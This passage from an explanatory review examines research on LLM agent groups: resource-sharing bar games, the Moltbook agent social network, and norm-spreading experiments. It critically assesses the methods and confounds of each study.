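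The seven agents typically sorted into two opposing tribes of three and one loner. With a capacity of 2, a tribe that requests together causes an overload, but a smaller one than a herd of seven would. With a capacity of 4, a tribe and the loner both fit. Among 15 agents, tribes lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40 per cent of group size, and raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67 per cent.

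The word "sophistication" hides a difference in information. The level 1 agent does not use its language model to decide. It tosses a coin weighted to request with probability *C*/*N*, where *N* is the number of agents, so the designer has built the ideal average demand into it. The agents at the other levels are told neither *C* nor *N*. For comparison, the chance of overload if all seven agents instead tossed a fair coin is easy to calculate:

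| Capacity | Coin weighted to *C*/7 | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The overload rates of these two coins also cross between capacities of 3 and 4, although neither coin involves learning, tribes or a language model. The weighted coin is set to fill the resource exactly, so it exceeds capacity about a third of the time at most capacities. The fair coin produces the same demand at any capacity, so it overloads the system often when capacity is low and rarely when it is high. At a capacity of 1, the tribal agents overloaded the system in 91.5 per cent of rounds, close to the fair coin's 94. Their average demand also stayed at three to four requests when there was room for more.

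Much of the crossover may therefore come from agents that request about half the time because they do not know the capacity. The levels differ, so learning and tribes have some effect, but the experiment does not isolate intelligence. A better test would give every level the same information about *C* and *N*. It would also count unused capacity, since a group can avoid every overload by requesting nothing.

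The tribes also depend on a separate program, which gives each agent a loyalty score and moves it to the tribe with the most similar *p* when its loyalty falls too low. Which agents end up together emerges from the game, but the tendency to form tribes is programmed in. Johnson acknowledges that we don't yet know whether such agents would form groups on their own.

The paper also reports that some individuals "profit handsomely" from scarcity. At a capacity of 1, tribal agents that followed their model's estimate won 84 per cent of rounds. A request can win only when there is no overload, which happened in 8.5 per cent of rounds. These agents therefore earned at least nine-tenths of their wins by holding back, which scored points but did not get them the resource.

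### The same game with larger models

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports a similar game in which commercial models themselves chose whether to make a request or hold back. This time the agents knew the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and a capacity of 2, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds. Smaller models from the same three companies did so in 53.8 per cent. If each agent had chosen by tossing a coin, the expected rate would be 31.25 per cent.

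The coin is a demanding comparison, because the instructions told each agent to maximise its own score. If the other three agents toss fair coins, an agent that requests wins whenever at most one of them also requests, which happens half the time. An agent that holds back wins only if all three request, which happens one time in eight. Each agent therefore has a reason to request more often. The two choices become equally good when every agent requests with a probability of about 0.65, and the system then overloads in about 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models came close to that overload rate, but the larger ones exceeded it, so the scoring rule does not account for all of the larger models' overloads.

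In Mori and Johnson's groups of three agents with identical personalities, the agents overloaded the system largely because they made requests so often. Mori and Johnson suggest that agents that reason alike act alike, which makes extreme demand more common, but by their own measure these agents' choices were almost uncorrelated. With a capacity of 1, agents overloaded the system in 25 per cent of rounds when one sentence of their instructions told them to be cautious, and in 89 per cent when it told them to be optimistic.

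This range of 64 points is more than three times the gap between large and small models. The 43 runs also varied personalities, the source of randomness and the number of players together with model size, and the researchers say the size comparison "may be partially confounded". The evidence that more capable agents cause more overload is therefore weak, but the agents clearly failed to share the resource well.

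*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) used agents that could communicate in a simulated space. According to Mori and Johnson, its 20 agents formed social groups but still kept the bar slightly over its limit.

### Moltbook, a social network for agents

In all these experiments, a researcher decides who meets whom. On Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, agents post, comment and vote much as people do on Reddit. People set up the agents and write their instructions, and software then runs them.

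De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 agents on Moltbook, up to early October. They found that, as on human sites, a few posts attracted most of the discussion. The rate of new comments also fell roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, so a ten-hour-old post received comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. However, a post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit.

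These patterns are emergent, and they need neither simple agents nor movement. The site may cause much of the effect, because its feed can rank posts by votes, which gives popular posts more readers whether the readers are people or programs.

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for a deeper kind of collective behaviour and did not find it. They converted posts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The average soon barely changed from day to day, but individual posts remained very different from one another. Agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked with, and none had lasting influence. Li and colleagues attribute this to the agents' inertia and to the lack of a shared memory, which ants have in their scent trails.

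Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, blame the structure of interaction instead. They analysed 2.4 million posts and 3.2 million comments from January to March, and treated the author and commenters of a thread within an hour as one group. Each group gets a score from 0 to 1, which is higher when its members belong to similar numbers of groups. The score is 1 if three members each belong to ten groups, and 0.25 if one belongs to ten and the others to one each.

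On a score that compares how active members are, Moltbook averaged 0.41, compared with 0.52 for Reddit and 0.69 for people meeting face to face at a conference. Lu and colleagues conclude that a few very active agents broadcast to passive audiences, and that this prevents norms from spreading through groups. The score measures broadcasting only indirectly. It uses activity across the whole site, so a balanced conversation still scores low if one participant is very active elsewhere on the site.

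They also report that 93.5 per cent of posts received no replies, whereas about 44 per cent of posts in the longer record of De Marzo and colleagues have at least one comment. The two studies cover different periods and use different methods to collect comments, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the earlier data missed many conversations.

To test whether structure is the cause, Lu and colleagues ran 1,040 simulations in which 100 agents with fixed rules met in pairs or in groups. When 5 per cent of agents started with a new norm, it reached about 91 per cent of all agents when they met in pairs but under 2 per cent when they met in groups of three. When 15 per cent started with it, it reached 97 per cent in groups of three. In groups, adoption therefore jumped suddenly once enough agents had the norm.

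The paper describes the agents' rules as the same throughout, but the rule for adopting the norm changed with the structure. In pairs, one adopter had a small chance of persuading another agent, while in groups an agent needed to see a majority of adopters. The simulations also make it hard to argue that a lack of cohesive groups holds Moltbook back, since the norm spread in pairs with the fewest initial adopters.

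Lu and colleagues then ran discussions among agents built on 22 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The software assigned the agents to groups, so the models could not affect the equality score, which was practically the same for all of them. Lu and colleagues nonetheless present this similarity as evidence that structure matters more than ability. The models could affect whether the group adopted the proposed norm, and under the same conditions adoption ranged from almost none with GLM-5 to almost everyone with GPT-5.4. Ability does not obviously explain this difference, since the much smaller Seed-OSS-36B also reached almost full adoption.

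*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its experiments with models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, how agents were connected poorly predicted the group's final belief, and some groups confidently agreed on false claims. It measured belief in a single statement, and its findings may not apply to larger models. Together, the two papers suggest that a model's own tendencies can matter more than how agents are connected when they discuss a claim or a norm.

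Moltbook is also a poor place to separate the effects of agents from those of their environment. Lu and colleagues flagged 66 per cent of active accounts as probable puppets, which post in coordinated or automated bursts, and they accept that without a second platform they cannot tell whether the agents or the site's design caused the pattern. De Marzo and colleagues cite a security firm's finding that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. They also excluded 33,578 posts that spam had flooded with about 10 million comments, roughly half of the comments they had stored. The number of weekly active agents has since fallen from about 124,000 at the launch to less than a tenth of that.

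### The age of the models

Most of these experiments used models well behind the best of late 2026. Johnson's agents are the furthest behind, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the largest of the six models has about 410 million parameters. The naming game and the work on critical group size used models from 2023 and 2024, and SwarmBench used models from early 2025. The newest models in the discussions run by Lu and colleagues date from early 2026, and the developers of those models have since released stronger ones.

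The age of the models matters little to the naming game's main result, because one group forming a convention shows that it can happen. Age matters more to the failures, because a model that reads long lists better might agree in groups of many thousands, and one that plans better might clear the obstacle in SwarmBench. Newer models might also share a scarce resource better or worse than those in Mori and Johnson's comparison, which is too loosely controlled to predict the direction. On Moltbook, owners choose their agents' models and can change them at any time, and researchers know which model an agent uses only if its profile reports it.
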